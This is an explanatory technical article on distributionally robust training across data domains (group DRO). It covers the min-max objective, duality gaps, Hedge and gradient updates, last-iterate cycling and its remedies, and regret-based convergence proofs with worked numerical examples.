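# Distributionally robust training across data domains: the min-max method and its convergence guarantees

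## What problem does training against the worst mixture of domains solve?

Distributionally robust training fits one machine-learning model to data from several sources, such as different hospitals, languages or kinds of text, so that the model works tolerably on all of them. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the data, which can be low even when the model fails on one source, especially a small one. The robust method instead minimises the error on the source where it is highest. The idea came to machine learning from operations research, where planners wanted decisions that would remain acceptable when the exact probabilities were unknown.

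A fake-news detector's average accuracy can hide much lower accuracy on some subjects. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares detectors on Weibo21, a collection of Chinese social-media posts sorted by subject. A detector called MMDFND averages 88.65% accuracy, but it scores 97.37% on military posts and 75.00% on science posts. Two stronger detectors have nearly the same average accuracy, 91.58% and 91.63%, but their accuracies on their weakest subjects are 86.96% and 89.66%.

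### The objective

A domain, or group, is one of m probability distributions, P_1 to P_m, that supply the training examples. Training adjusts the model's parameters w. A loss function scores each prediction, with lower scores for better ones, and the risk R_i(w) is the model's expected loss on an example from domain i. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the pooled training examples. If a share p_i of the examples comes from domain i, ERM minimises p_1 R_1(w) + … + p_m R_m(w), apart from sampling error.

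Those shares often depend on accidents of data collection. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) describes a medical case where each group is made up of patients who had the same combination of tests. The shares then reflect which tests doctors ordered at the time, and clinical practice changes. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) raises a similar problem in federated learning, which trains a central model on data that stay on many separate devices. Whether a phone contributes can depend on whether it is charging or online, which has little to do with who will use the finished model.

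A language model can predict a domain's text less well when that domain is a small share of the training data, even if data for the domain are plentiful. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, trained a model on Yelp reviews and measured a perplexity of 32 on other reviews (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). When reviews made up 10% of the training text and news the other 90%, perplexity on reviews rose to 43.

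Robust training drops the fixed shares. Let q be a list of mixture weights, non-negative numbers q_1 to q_m that sum to one. The set of all such lists is the simplex: a line segment for two domains, a triangle for three, with one corner per domain. If the model later meets the domains in proportions q, its expected loss is the q-weighted average of the risks. The robust method chooses w to make that average as small as possible under the least favourable proportions:

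min over w, max over q in the simplex, of q_1 R_1(w) + … + q_m R_m(w)

Suppose an adversary sees w and then chooses the mixture of domains that maximizes the model's expected loss. If that maximum is 0.3, the expected loss is at most 0.3 on every mixture of the m domains, including mixtures nobody anticipated. This guarantee does not extend to domains absent from training.

For any fixed w, the adversary can maximise the risk by putting all the weight on the domain where R_i(w) is largest, because a weighted average of the m risks cannot exceed the largest of them. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives the same argument in terms of linear programming. The objective is linear in q, and a linear function on the simplex reaches its maximum at a corner. Minimising over the worst mixture is therefore the same as minimising the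 largest R_i(w), and both versions are called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO.

The version with q is still useful because mixture weights can change gradually, whereas the worst domain can switch abruptly as w changes. Practical algorithms adjust w and q together.

### Two domains and one parameter

Suppose the model has a single parameter w. Domain A has risk w² and domain B has risk (w−1)², so w = 0 is best for A and w = 1 is best for B. If 90% of the data comes from A, ERM minimises 0.9w² + 0.1(w−1)². The derivative, 2w − 0.2, is zero at w = 0.1, where the risk is 0.01 on A and 0.81 on B. More data in the same proportions would not change this result, because the calculation uses the exact risks.

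The robust choice minimises the larger of the two domains' risks. Below w = 0.5, domain B has the higher risk, and raising w reduces it. Above 0.5, domain A has the higher risk, and lowering w reduces it. The robust choice is therefore w = 0.5, where both domains have risk 0.25. This greatly reduces B's risk but increases A's. At the original proportions, the average risk rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so the robust choice is worse for anyone who is sure that the 90/10 split will persist.

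If the adversary commits to a weight s on B and 1−s on A, the best reply is w = s, which gives risk s(1−s). This risk is highest at s = 0.5, so the hardest mixture is half A and half B, again with risk 0.25.

Equal weights solve the worst-case problem in this example only because the two risks have the same shape, so balancing the domains by hand does not solve it in general. If B's risk were 4(w−1)², training on equal weights would give w = 0.8 and a worst risk of 0.64. The robust answer would be w = 2/3, with risk 4/9 on both domains, and the adversary would put two thirds of the weight on A.

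Mohri and colleagues prove that ERM can fall short in the same way under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. Their example has a single input and two labels. The label is always 1 in the first domain, while both labels are equally likely in the second. ERM on equal amounts of data from each domain gives label 1 a probability of 3/4, for a loss of about 0.29 on the first domain and 0.84 on the second. The robust predictor gives each label a probability of 1/2 and has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, on both. So even with infinite data, ERM's loss on its worst domain is about 0.14 higher than the robust predictor's.

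In the example, the robust predictor reaches a loss of 0.69 on the coin toss, the lowest any predictor can achieve, but to do so it more than doubles the loss on a perfectly predictable domain. It is unclear whether raw losses are the right thing to compare across domains, and several later methods subtract a reference loss before comparing.

### Saddle points and the duality gap

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Both w² and (w−1)² are convex. Any average of them with non-negative weights is also convex, and so is the larger of the two, although it has a kink at w = 0.5, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1. If no small change to w lowers a convex function, no large change does either.

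A saddle point is a pair (w, q) at which changing w alone cannot lower the objective and changing q alone cannot raise it. In the example, it is w = 0.5 with a weight of one half on each domain. With those weights, the objective equals (w−0.5)² + 0.25, which is lowest at w = 0.5. At that w, both risks are 0.25, so the objective is 0.25 whatever the weights. Putting all the weight on one domain would not give a saddle point with w = 0.5, because the objective would then be lowest at w = 0 for A or w = 1 for B. The corner argument covers only the adversary's reply to a fixed w, while at a saddle point w must also minimize the objective for the given q.

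At a saddle point, the order of moves does not matter. In general, moving second is an advantage, so the highest risk the adversary can guarantee by choosing the mixture first is at most the lowest worst-case risk achievable when w is chosen first. Minimax theorems, the first of which John von Neumann proved in 1928, give conditions under which the two values are equal. Here they are equal if the risks are convex and continuous in w and w ranges over a closed, bounded convex set.

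Without convexity, the two values can differ, in which case no saddle point exists. If w in the example can only be 0 or 1, the adversary can respond to either value by picking the domain where the risk is 1. If the adversary must choose first, its best choice is an equal mixture of the domains, and the risk is 0.5. The risks of a neural network are not convex in its parameters, so the theorems do not guarantee a saddle point.

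The duality gap measures how far a pair is from being a saddle point. For a returned w and a returned q, it is the worst mixture's loss at that w, minus the lowest loss that any parameters attain at that q. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, use it as their measure of error, and the reason takes two lines:

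- For any parameters, the loss at the returned q is no higher than the loss at the worst q. The lowest loss at the returned q is therefore no higher than the best achievable worst-case loss.
- Subtracting this smaller number from the worst-case loss of the returned w gives at least as much as subtracting the best achievable value. So the gap is at least the distance of w from the robust optimum.

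The table applies the definition to the quadratic example.

| w | Weights on A and B | Worst risk at w | Lowest risk at these weights | Duality gap | True distance from 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3025 | 0.24 | 0.0625 | 0.0525 |
| 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

In a real problem we don't know the last column, because it depends on the optimum. We can compute the gap from just the worst risk at w and the solution of an ordinary training problem with fixed weights. A small gap guarantees that w is good, but a large gap doesn't prove that w is bad, since q may be the poor choice, as the third row shows. The two-line argument doesn't use convexity, but convexity makes the fixed-weight problem tractable and allows the gap to reach zero.

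### From uncertain demand to mixtures of domains

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit distributionally robust optimisation to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Robust optimisation began separately in 1973, when Soyster proposed choosing the decision that does best against the worst value an unknown quantity might take. This needs no probabilities, but it treats rare and common values alike, so it can be far too cautious. Distributionally robust optimisation combines probabilities with worst-case protection by minimising the expected loss under the worst distribution in a set of candidates, called the ambiguity set.

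The result depends on which distributions the set contains. One popular choice, which Ben-Tal and colleagues introduced in 2013, is a ball containing all distributions within a chosen divergence of the observed data. A divergence measures how much two distributions differ. During training, the adversary can reweight individual examples in any way that stays within that limit.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, showed that for classification this freedom keeps robust training from producing a more robust classifier. Suppose the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The adversary moves weight onto the mistakes, and the error it can produce depends only on how common they were originally. The classifier with the fewest mistakes on the original distribution therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, so the robust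 objective picks the same classifier as ordinary training, unless the adversary can already push the error to 100%. They found much the same for the smoother losses that people use in training, along with greater sensitivity to outliers.

Their remedy was to give all examples in the same category the same weight. The user defines the categories, and the adversary can change only their shares, not the distribution of data within each one. If the categories are the class labels, this is label shift, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. On the standard Adult dataset, ERM had an error of 15.3%, which rose to 30.4% under the worst permitted shift in class shares. Training against the ball did no better, with errors of 15.4% and 30.4%. Training against shifts in class shares raised the ordinary error to 18.7% but lowered the worst-case error to 19.1%.

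Other work found the same excessive pessimism. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, point out that an example can have a high loss because its label is noisy, and an adversary that can freely reweight both inputs and labels will upweight such examples. In language modelling, the hardest sentences are often ungrammatical. When Oren and colleagues let the adversary reweight arbitrary groups of sentences, perplexity on reviews exceeded 80, compared with 43 for the ordinary model.

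Three papers from 2019 gave the domain version its present form. Mohri and colleagues let the target be any mixture of the clients' distributions and described training as a two-player game. Oren and colleagues automatically sorted sentences into ten topics and let the adversary change the mix, but capped how far any topic's share could grow. Sagawa and colleagues applied the full simplex to large neural networks, using groups based on prior knowledge of misleading correlations in the data. According to *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), later uses include choosing the data mixture for pre-training language models, fitting models to the preferences of different groups of people, and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

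Restricting the adversary to domain mixtures removes the need to choose a radius for the ball, but someone has to supply the domains, and the result depends on how sensible that grouping is. The domains may also differ from one another far more than a small ball around the pooled data would allow. Outliers are still a problem, because one corrupted or very noisy domain can have the largest risk at every w and so determine the entire objective. *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) partly addresses this by capping each mixture weight. With ten domains and a cap of one half, the adversary has to spread its weight over at least two domains, and the objective becomes the average risk of the two worst.

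## How are the model and the mixture updated together?

Every round of training changes both the model and the mixture. Zhang and colleagues use the following procedure, in which the step sizes η_w and η_q are positive numbers that control how far each of them moves:

1. Start from any w, with a weight of 1/m on each domain.
2. Draw one example from each domain i. Compute its loss ℓ_i at the current w and the gradient g_i, which points in the direction of w that raises this loss fastest.
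3. Update the model by replacing w with w − η_w (q_1 g_1 + … + q_m g_m). If the result lies outside the permitted set, move to the nearest point inside it.
4. Update the mixture by multiplying each q_i by exp(η_q ℓ_i), then dividing all the weights by their sum.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds, and return the average of all the w's visited.

Steps 3 and 4 both use the w and q from the start of the round, so their order does not matter. The rule in step 4 is Hedge, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997. It is also known as multiplicative weights or exponentiated gradient. Some versions draw fewer examples per round, which changes the amount of computation.

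In the quadratic example, the risk is w² on domain A and (w−1)² on domain B. One round of updates might start from w = 0 and q = (0.5, 0.5), with η_w = 0.25 and η_q = 1, and use the exact risks instead of sampled losses. The risks are then 0 on A and 1 on B, so Hedge multiplies A's weight by 1 and B's by e, about 2.718, which gives 0.5 and 1.359. Dividing by their sum gives q = (0.269, 0.731). The slopes of the two risks are 0 and −2, so the weighted gradient under the starting q is −1 and w moves to 0.25.

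This update is simultaneous. Sagawa and colleagues instead alternate, updating q first and then using the new weights to update the model. With their method, the weighted gradient is 0.731 × (−2) = −1.462, and w moves to about 0.366.

### Both steps as mirror descent

Both rules come from mirror descent. In each round, mirror descent picks the point that optimizes a linear approximation of the objective, with a penalty for moving away from the old point. The two rules take different forms because they use different penalties.

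For the model, the penalty is half the squared distance. Writing g for the weighted gradient, the new point w′ minimises

η_w g·w′ + ½‖w′ − w‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w′ = w − η_w g, which is ordinary gradient descent.

For the mixture, the penalty is the relative entropy between the new weights and the old ones. The new weights q′ maximise

η_q Σ q′_i ℓ_i − Σ q′_i ln(q′_i / q_i)

among weights that sum to one. At the maximum, the derivative η_q ℓ_i − ln(q′_i / q_i) − 1 must be the same number for every domain, since otherwise shifting a little weight between two domains would raise the total. So ln(q′_i / q_i) equals η_q ℓ_i plus a constant, and q′_i is proportional to q_i exp(η_q ℓ_i). Dividing by the sum fixes the constant.

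Squared distance would also work for q, but it works less well on the simplex. In the example, a plain gradient step takes the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 1.5), and the nearest point of the simplex is (0, 1), so domain A would have zero weight after one round. Hedge keeps every weight positive, and if losses lie between 0 and 1, the ratio of any two weights changes by at most a factor of exp(η_q) per round. The entropy penalty also suits large numbers of domains, because the relative entropy between a single domain and the equal mixture is only ln m. The logarithms of m in the convergence bounds come from this quantity.

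### Why the mixture should move smoothly

If the weights start equal, repeated Hedge steps make each domain's weight proportional to the exponential of η_q times its total loss so far. A larger step size η_q therefore puts more of the weight on the domain with the highest total loss. If one of two domains has a total loss 1 higher than the other's, its weight is about 1.1 times the other's with η_q = 0.1, and about 22,000 times with η_q = 10.

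The rule that Oren and colleagues used is close to updating the mixture with an infinitely large step. They rank topics by average past loss and, starting from the top, give each topic as much weight as the cap allows until all the weight is assigned. If a topic's weight can be at most five times its share of the data, examples from the top topics count five times and nearly all the others get zero weight.

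Small errors in the estimated losses can then cause large changes in training. Suppose two domains have average losses of 0.50 and 0.51, and noise raises the first estimate to 0.52. Without a cap, all the weight moves from the second domain to the first, and the model's gradient changes with it. For a loss difference of 0.02, a Hedge step with η_q = 0.1 moves a weight only from 0.5 to 0.5005.

Jumping can also make the usual convergence proof inapplicable, because the proof requires both players to have low regret. A player's regret is how much worse its choices did than the best single choice in hindsight. Suppose the losses on two domains are (0.5, 0) in the first round and then alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0). After the first round, an adversary that always picks the domain with the largest past total loss picks the one with zero loss every time. Picking either domain throughout would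 have collected a total loss of about T/2 over T rounds, so the adversary's regret grows in proportion to T. Hedge, with a suitable step size, keeps its regret to the order of √T on any sequence of bounded losses.

Oren and colleagues found that training could become unstable when the adversary had a lot of freedom. To fix this, they kept the cap at or below five times a topic's share of the data, gave every topic at least a tenth of its ordinary weight, and replaced the plain average of past losses with one that favours recent rounds. Training then converged reliably, so a jumping rule can work with enough damping. Sagawa and colleagues also saw instability with the earlier rule under some settings, and they credit their own method's stability to its gradient-based update of q. The method adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

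### Simultaneous and alternating updates

In the quadratic example, both kinds of update overshoot the saddle point at w = 0.5 before converging to it. With the step sizes above, w peaks at about 0.75 in the fifth round with simultaneous updates and at about 0.68 in the fourth with alternating ones. Close to the saddle point, the remaining distance shrinks by about 13% per round on average with simultaneous updates and 29% with alternating ones. The alternating model step uses the mixture the adversary has just updated, while the simultaneous step uses the one from the previous round.

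Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*, proved that alternating updates have a similar advantage in a broad class of problems. Near the solution, they converge at close to the best possible rate, much faster than simultaneous updates. The theorem requires the objective to curve upwards in one player's variables and downwards in the other's. Group DRO does not meet this condition because its objective is linear in q, so any damping must come from the curvature of the risks in w.

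*Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (2024) points out that most theory nevertheless covers simultaneous updates, which are easier to analyse, while training code more often alternates. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm also alternates, but their proof applies a theorem about simultaneous mirror descent. The algorithm uses each example first to raise its domain's weight and then to compute the gradient that this weight multiplies, so examples with high losses count slightly more than they should. This bias is small when η_q is small.

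### How the last iterate can fail

Suppose domains A and B have linear risks, (1+w)/2 on A and (1−w)/2 on B, with w between −1 and 1. The saddle point is w = 0 with equal weights, where both risks are 0.5. When w is positive, A has the higher risk, so the adversary moves weight to A. The model's update then lowers w, but by the time w reaches zero, most of the weight is on A, so w keeps falling. B then has the higher risk, and the process repeats in the other direction.

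The table shows simultaneous updates starting from w = 0.2 and equal weights, with exact risks and the same step sizes as before. It lists the rounds at which w swings farthest from zero.

| Round | w | Worst risk at w | Average of all earlier w's | Worst risk at that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | – | – |
| 14 | −0.29 | 0.65 | −0.017 | 0.508 |
| 27 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.004 | 0.502 |
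| 42 | −0.58 | 0.79 | −0.013 | 0.506 |
| 57 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.003 | 0.502 |

The swings widen until w reaches the ends of its interval. With infinitely small steps, the pair (w, q) would travel round a closed loop. A step of finite size follows the tangent to the loop, so it lands slightly outside. Smaller steps slow this outward drift but can't reverse it. Alternating updates avoid the drift in this example, but they circle at about the same distance and don't converge either.

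The updates show why the average does well here. In each round, Hedge adds η_q times the difference between the two risks to the logarithm of q_A/q_B, and that difference is w. With η_q = 1, the logarithm is therefore the sum of all the w's so far, so the average of w is the logarithm divided by the number of rounds. This average must shrink towards zero unless the weights become ever more lopsided. More generally, if both players' average regret goes to zero, the averaged pair approaches a saddle point, even if the individual iterates do not.

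In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) proved that when two players, each with two actions, take gradient steps of a fixed size, they move away from equilibrium, yet their regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

Noise makes the individual iterates worse. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, studied players who both use Hedge with fixed step sizes and draw their actions at random. In matching pennies, which has the same structure as the straight-line example, players who start exactly at the equilibrium would stay there without randomness. Random draws move them away from it, and in the long run they spend almost all their time playing a single action with near certainty. In group DRO, the adversary would have nearly all its weight on one domain at any given moment, even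 if the correct mixture weights all domains equally.

### Remedies for the last iterate

Averaging solves the problem when the risks are convex, and it requires storing only one extra copy of the parameters, because the running average can be updated with each new w. But in a neural network, the average of two good sets of parameters may be bad. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) give this in *The Harder Path* as one reason why researchers look for methods whose last iterate converges.

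One remedy is to update the model and the mixture using estimates of the gradients at their next position. The extragradient method takes a trial step, measures the gradients there, then returns to the starting point and uses those gradients for the real step. In the straight-line example, this shrinks the distance to the saddle point by about 3% per round, while plain simultaneous steps increase it by about 3%. Optimistic methods avoid the second measurement by predicting the next gradient from the last two.

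Regularisation adds a curved term to each player's objective. The curvature damps the cycles, but the method then converges to the saddle point of a slightly different problem, so the term has to be small or shrink over time.

Anchoring pulls the iterates back towards the starting point, with a force that fades. Kim and Alacaoglu (2026), in *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, analyse a simple form of it. Write z for w and q together, z_0 for the starting point and G for the gradients, with the sign reversed for the adversary. Each round moves to

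(1 − β_t) z_t + β_t z_0 − η_t G(z_t)

and then to the nearest permitted point. The pull β_t falls as 1/t and the step η_t falls as t^(−3/4). The pull distorts the solution by an amount of order β_t/η_t, which is t^(−1/4). It also makes the method gradually forget old noise, and the error that remains from noise has the same order, t^(−1/4). Their proof compares the noisy run with an imaginary noise-free run from the same starting point.

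A fourth approach turns average iterates into last iterates. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) let each player run any learning algorithm in private but play the running average of its choices, so the last strategy played is exactly the algorithm's average. The algorithm needs the payoffs from the latest private choices, which nobody played. If payoffs are linear, the player can recover them in round t by multiplying the latest observed payoffs by t and subtracting the sum of the payoffs recovered in earlier rounds.

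This doesn't carry over to most group DRO problems, because the risks are usually curved in w. Suppose the private choices are w = 0 and then w = 1, with risks of 0 and 1 on domain A. The model plays 0 and then 0.5, so the adversary sees risks of 0 and 0.25. The recovery formula gives 2 × 0.25 − 0 = 0.5 for the second round, but the true risk of the private choice was 1. Cai and colleagues state the restriction to linear payoffs and note that extragradient and optimistic gradient methods do not need it.

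### What survives gradient noise

The next table shows how fast the last iterate's error falls with the number of rounds T, ignoring constants. The rates for exact gradients are from Cai and colleagues' survey. Those for noisy gradients are from Kim and Alacaoglu, except for the last row, which is also from Cai and colleagues.

| Method | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Extragradient or optimistic gradient | T^(−1/2) | No general rate; can be unstable |
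| Regularisation, T fixed in advance | (log T)/T | T^(−1/4) |
| Regularisation, T not fixed | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/5) |
| Anchoring | 1/T, combined with extragradient or optimistic steps | T^(−1/4), or T^(−1/2) with two gradients per example |
| Average-to-last reduction, linear payoffs only | 1/T | T^(−1/5), when players see only their own payoffs |

The warning about instability comes from *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent* (2026), which says that methods of this type may accumulate noise or need a second sample in each round. The reduction's trouble with noise has a different cause. Its recovery formula multiplies any error in the observed payoffs by t. Cai and colleagues compensate by repeating each strategy for a number of rounds that grows as t⁴, which is why their rate drops so far.

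Averaged iterates reach T^(−1/2) under noise without any correction for it. Halving the error takes 4 times as many rounds at that rate, compared with 16 times as many at T^(−1/4). Kim and Alacaoglu also reach T^(−1/2) by evaluating each example at both the current and the previous parameters, which lets them correct a running estimate of the gradient. Ordinary training allows this because the same examples can go through the model twice. In their experiments on a 50-by-50 matrix game and a robust regression problem, this version beat the other methods, while the one-gradient version did about as well as them or slightly better.

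Their theorems should apply to group DRO with smooth, convex risks, but they measure changes in q by squared distance, so they lose Hedge's advantage when there are many domains. Adding optimism to Hedge is not a substitute. Cai and colleagues report that the average iterate of optimistic Hedge converges quickly, but its last iterate can converge arbitrarily slowly even with exact gradients.

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (2026) reports that plain gradient steps with noise converge in the last iterate at a rate of (log t)/t^(1/3) when the game is co-coercive. Co-coercivity rules out pure rotation, because it requires that if a move changes the players' gradients, part of the change points along the move. Group DRO does not meet this condition, even in the quadratic example. Changing q alone alters the model's gradient but not the adversary's, which is the list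 of risks, so no part of the change points along the move.

Fiegel and colleagues proved that when players see only their own payoffs and can't communicate, no method can guarantee that the last iterate converges faster than T^(−1/4). As one player nears its best mixture, the other learns slowly because its options become harder to tell apart. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) restores the T^(−1/2) rate by letting the players see each other's actions. The lower bound need not apply to group DRO, where one program runs both players and has access to all their information.

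For their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues kept the model from whichever pass through the data had the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. They did not average their networks or use any of the remedies above. A similar rule would work well in the straight-line example, because w passes close to zero on every swing. At round 20, w is 0.008 and the worst risk is 0.504, although the adversary has 81% of its weight on domain B. With many parameters, the path can circle the saddle point without coming near it, so the choice depends on validation results and no convergence theorem supports it.

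## How is convergence proved when the gradients are random?

When the risks are convex, the average of the w's visited in training approaches the robust optimum at a rate of order 1/√T, even if each gradient is computed from a few random examples. The proof bounds each player's regret separately, then shows that the duality gap is at most the sum of the two regrets divided by T. Random gradients complicate one step because regret is measured against the best choice in hindsight, which depends on the noise. Two published proofs mishandled this kind of dependence, and their authors later revised them.

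### From regret to the duality gap

Write F(w, q) for the weighted risk q_1 R_1(w) + … + q_m R_m(w), and w_t and q_t for the parameters and the mixture in round t. With all sums running over the T rounds, the two regrets are

Reg_w = Σ F(w_t, q_t) − min over w of Σ F(w, q_t)

Reg_q = max over q of Σ F(w_t, q) − Σ F(w_t, q_t)

Adding them cancels the sum they share:

Reg_w + Reg_q = max over q of Σ F(w_t, q) − min over w of Σ F(w, q_t)

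Now let w̄ and q̄ be the averages of the w_t and the q_t. The risks are convex, so F(w̄, q) is at most the average of the F(w_t, q), whatever q is. F is linear in q, so F(w, q̄) equals the average of the F(w, q_t), whatever w is. Dividing by T therefore gives

max over q of F(w̄, q) − min over w of F(w, q̄) ≤ (Reg_w + Reg_q)/T

The left side is the duality gap of the averages. Without convexity the argument fails at the first of these steps.

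We can check the bound on the first two rounds of simultaneous updates in the quadratic example. The model plays 0 and then 0.25, while the mixture goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.269, 0.731). The model's regret is 0.455 and the adversary's is 0.634, so the bound on the duality gap is half their sum, 0.545. The averages w̄ = 0.125 and q̄ = (0.384, 0.616) have a duality gap of 0.766 − 0.237 = 0.529. The bound is slightly higher than the gap because the risks are curved, and the two would be equal if the risks were linear.

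The argument does not depend on which algorithms the players use. In multi-distribution learning, the learner may choose which domain to sample from. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023) observes that all existing algorithms for this problem fit the pattern of two low-regret players.

### The regret of gradient descent

Suppose w is restricted to a closed, bounded convex set. Let D² be the maximum of ½‖w − w_1‖² over that set, and let G be an upper bound on the norm of every domain's gradient. Let g_t be the exact gradient of F(w, q_t) with respect to w at w_t. It is a weighted average of the domains' gradients, so its norm is at most G.

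Take any permitted point u. Moving to the nearest point of a convex set never increases the distance to a point inside the set, so

‖w_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖w_t − η_w g_t − u‖² = ‖w_t − u‖² − 2η_w g_t·(w_t − u) + η_w²‖g_t‖²

Rearranging this gives

g_t·(w_t − u) ≤ (‖w_t − u‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − u‖²)/(2η_w) + η_w‖g_t‖²/2

When we add up all T rounds, every squared distance cancels except the first and the last. The last has a minus sign, so we can drop it:

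Σ g_t·(w_t − u) ≤ D²/η_w + η_w G²T/2

Convexity now comes in a second time. A convex function lies above its tangents, so F(w_t, q_t) − F(u, q_t) is at most g_t·(w_t − u). The right-hand side therefore limits the regret against every u, including the best one. It is smallest at η_w = √2·D/(G√T), which gives

Reg_w ≤ √2·DG√T

The inequality for Σ g_t·(w_t − u) holds for any vectors g_t of length at most G, and the proof for noisy gradients relies on this.

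### The regret of Hedge

Assume that losses lie between 0 and 1. In round t, Hedge divides the weights by Z_t, the sum over i of q_{t,i} exp(η_q R_i(w_t)). The proof bounds the product Z_1 × … × Z_T from below and above.

For the lower limit, imagine leaving out all the divisions. Each weight would start at 1/m and end at 1/m times the exponential of η_q times that domain's total risk. The product of the Z_t is the sum of these undivided weights, so it is at least as large as the largest of them. If S is the highest total risk of any domain, then

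Σ ln Z_t ≥ η_q S − ln m

The upper limit comes from Hoeffding's lemma. It says that if a random number x lies in an interval of length c, the logarithm of the average of exp(x) exceeds the average of x by at most c²/8. In this case x is η_q times a risk, so c is η_q, and

Σ ln Z_t ≤ η_q Σ F(w_t, q_t) + η_q²T/8

Because F is linear in q, the best mixture in hindsight puts all its weight on one domain, and its total is S. Combining the two limits gives

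Reg_q = S − Σ F(w_t, q_t) ≤ (ln m)/η_q + η_q T/8

With η_q = √(8(ln m)/T), this is √(T(ln m)/2).

D² and ln m play the same part in the two bounds. Each is the largest penalty, half the squared distance or the relative entropy, between the player's starting point and anything the bound compares it with. Together the bounds show that with exact gradients

duality gap ≤ (√2·DG + √((ln m)/2))/√T

In the quadratic example, suppose w must lie between 0 and 1 and starts at 0. Then D² = 0.5, G = 2 and m = 2, and the bound is 2.59/√T. It guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after about 67,000 rounds. The updates reach that gap much sooner, but the bound must hold for every convex problem with the same D, G and m, including ones with linear risks.

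### What noise changes

During training, the algorithm has only an estimate ĝ_t of the gradient g_t. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, ĝ_t is the q_t-weighted average of the gradients on the round's examples. It is unbiased, meaning that its expected value, given everything that happened before round t, is g_t. This holds only if w_t and q_t are fixed before the algorithm draws the round's examples. Sagawa and colleagues' alternating update does not quite meet this condition, so it has a small bias.

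Write e_t = g_t − ĝ_t for the noise. Then

Σ g_t·(w_t − u) = Σ ĝ_t·(w_t − u) + Σ e_t·(w_t − u)

The algorithm updates with ĝ_t, so the earlier inequality applies to the first sum. If we fix u before training starts, every term of the second sum has expected value zero, because w_t depends only on earlier noise. The expected regret against a fixed u therefore has the same bound as before.

The duality gap, however, compares w̄ and q̄ with the best replies in hindsight. Suppose domain A's sampled losses happen to be lower than its true risk for a while. The adversary then gives A too little weight and the model is trained too little on it, so A may end up with the highest total risk. A would then be the adversary's best reply in hindsight, and its noise terms would no longer average out to zero, because the choice of A depends on the noise.

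For example, suppose each of ten domains independently has a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability in each round, whatever w is. After 100 rounds, every domain has an expected total loss of 50, but the highest of the ten totals is about 58 on average.

*Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) describes the problem in terms of martingales. A martingale is a running total whose next step has expected value zero, given the past. The noise terms add up to a martingale when u is fixed, but not when we take the maximum over u.

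### The ghost iterate

Nemirovski and colleagues published a remedy in 2009. Alongside the real parameters, imagine a second sequence v_1, v_2, … that also starts at w_1 but takes its gradient steps on the noise:

v_{t+1} = the permitted point nearest to v_t − η e_t

This is the ghost iterate. A training program could not compute it, because e_t depends on the unknown exact gradient, but the sequence only has to exist in the proof. Adding and subtracting v_t splits the noise term in two:

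Σ e_t·(w_t − u) = Σ e_t·(w_t − v_t) + Σ e_t·(v_t − u)

In the first sum, both w_t and v_t depend only on noise from earlier rounds. Each term has an expected value of zero, and u has disappeared from it. The second sum still contains u, but it is the regret of gradient descent on the vectors e_t. That regret has an upper limit for every u at once, however u depends on the noise. Since e_t is the difference of two vectors no longer than G, its length is at most 2G, and

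Σ e_t·(v_t − u) ≤ D²/η + 2ηG²T

So the best u in hindsight gains only a little more from the noise than the ghost iterate does, and the ghost iterate gains nothing on average because it is fixed before each noise term is drawn.

If the ghost uses the model's step size η_w, the expected regret is at most 2D²/η_w + 5η_w G²T/2. The step size 2D/(G√(5T)) minimizes this bound, reducing it to 2√5·DG√T, or about 4.47·DG√T. Zhang and colleagues prove the model's regret bound with exactly this step size and constant. Because the ghost exists only in the proof, its step size can differ from the model's. Choosing the two separately reduces the constant to 3√2, about 4.24.

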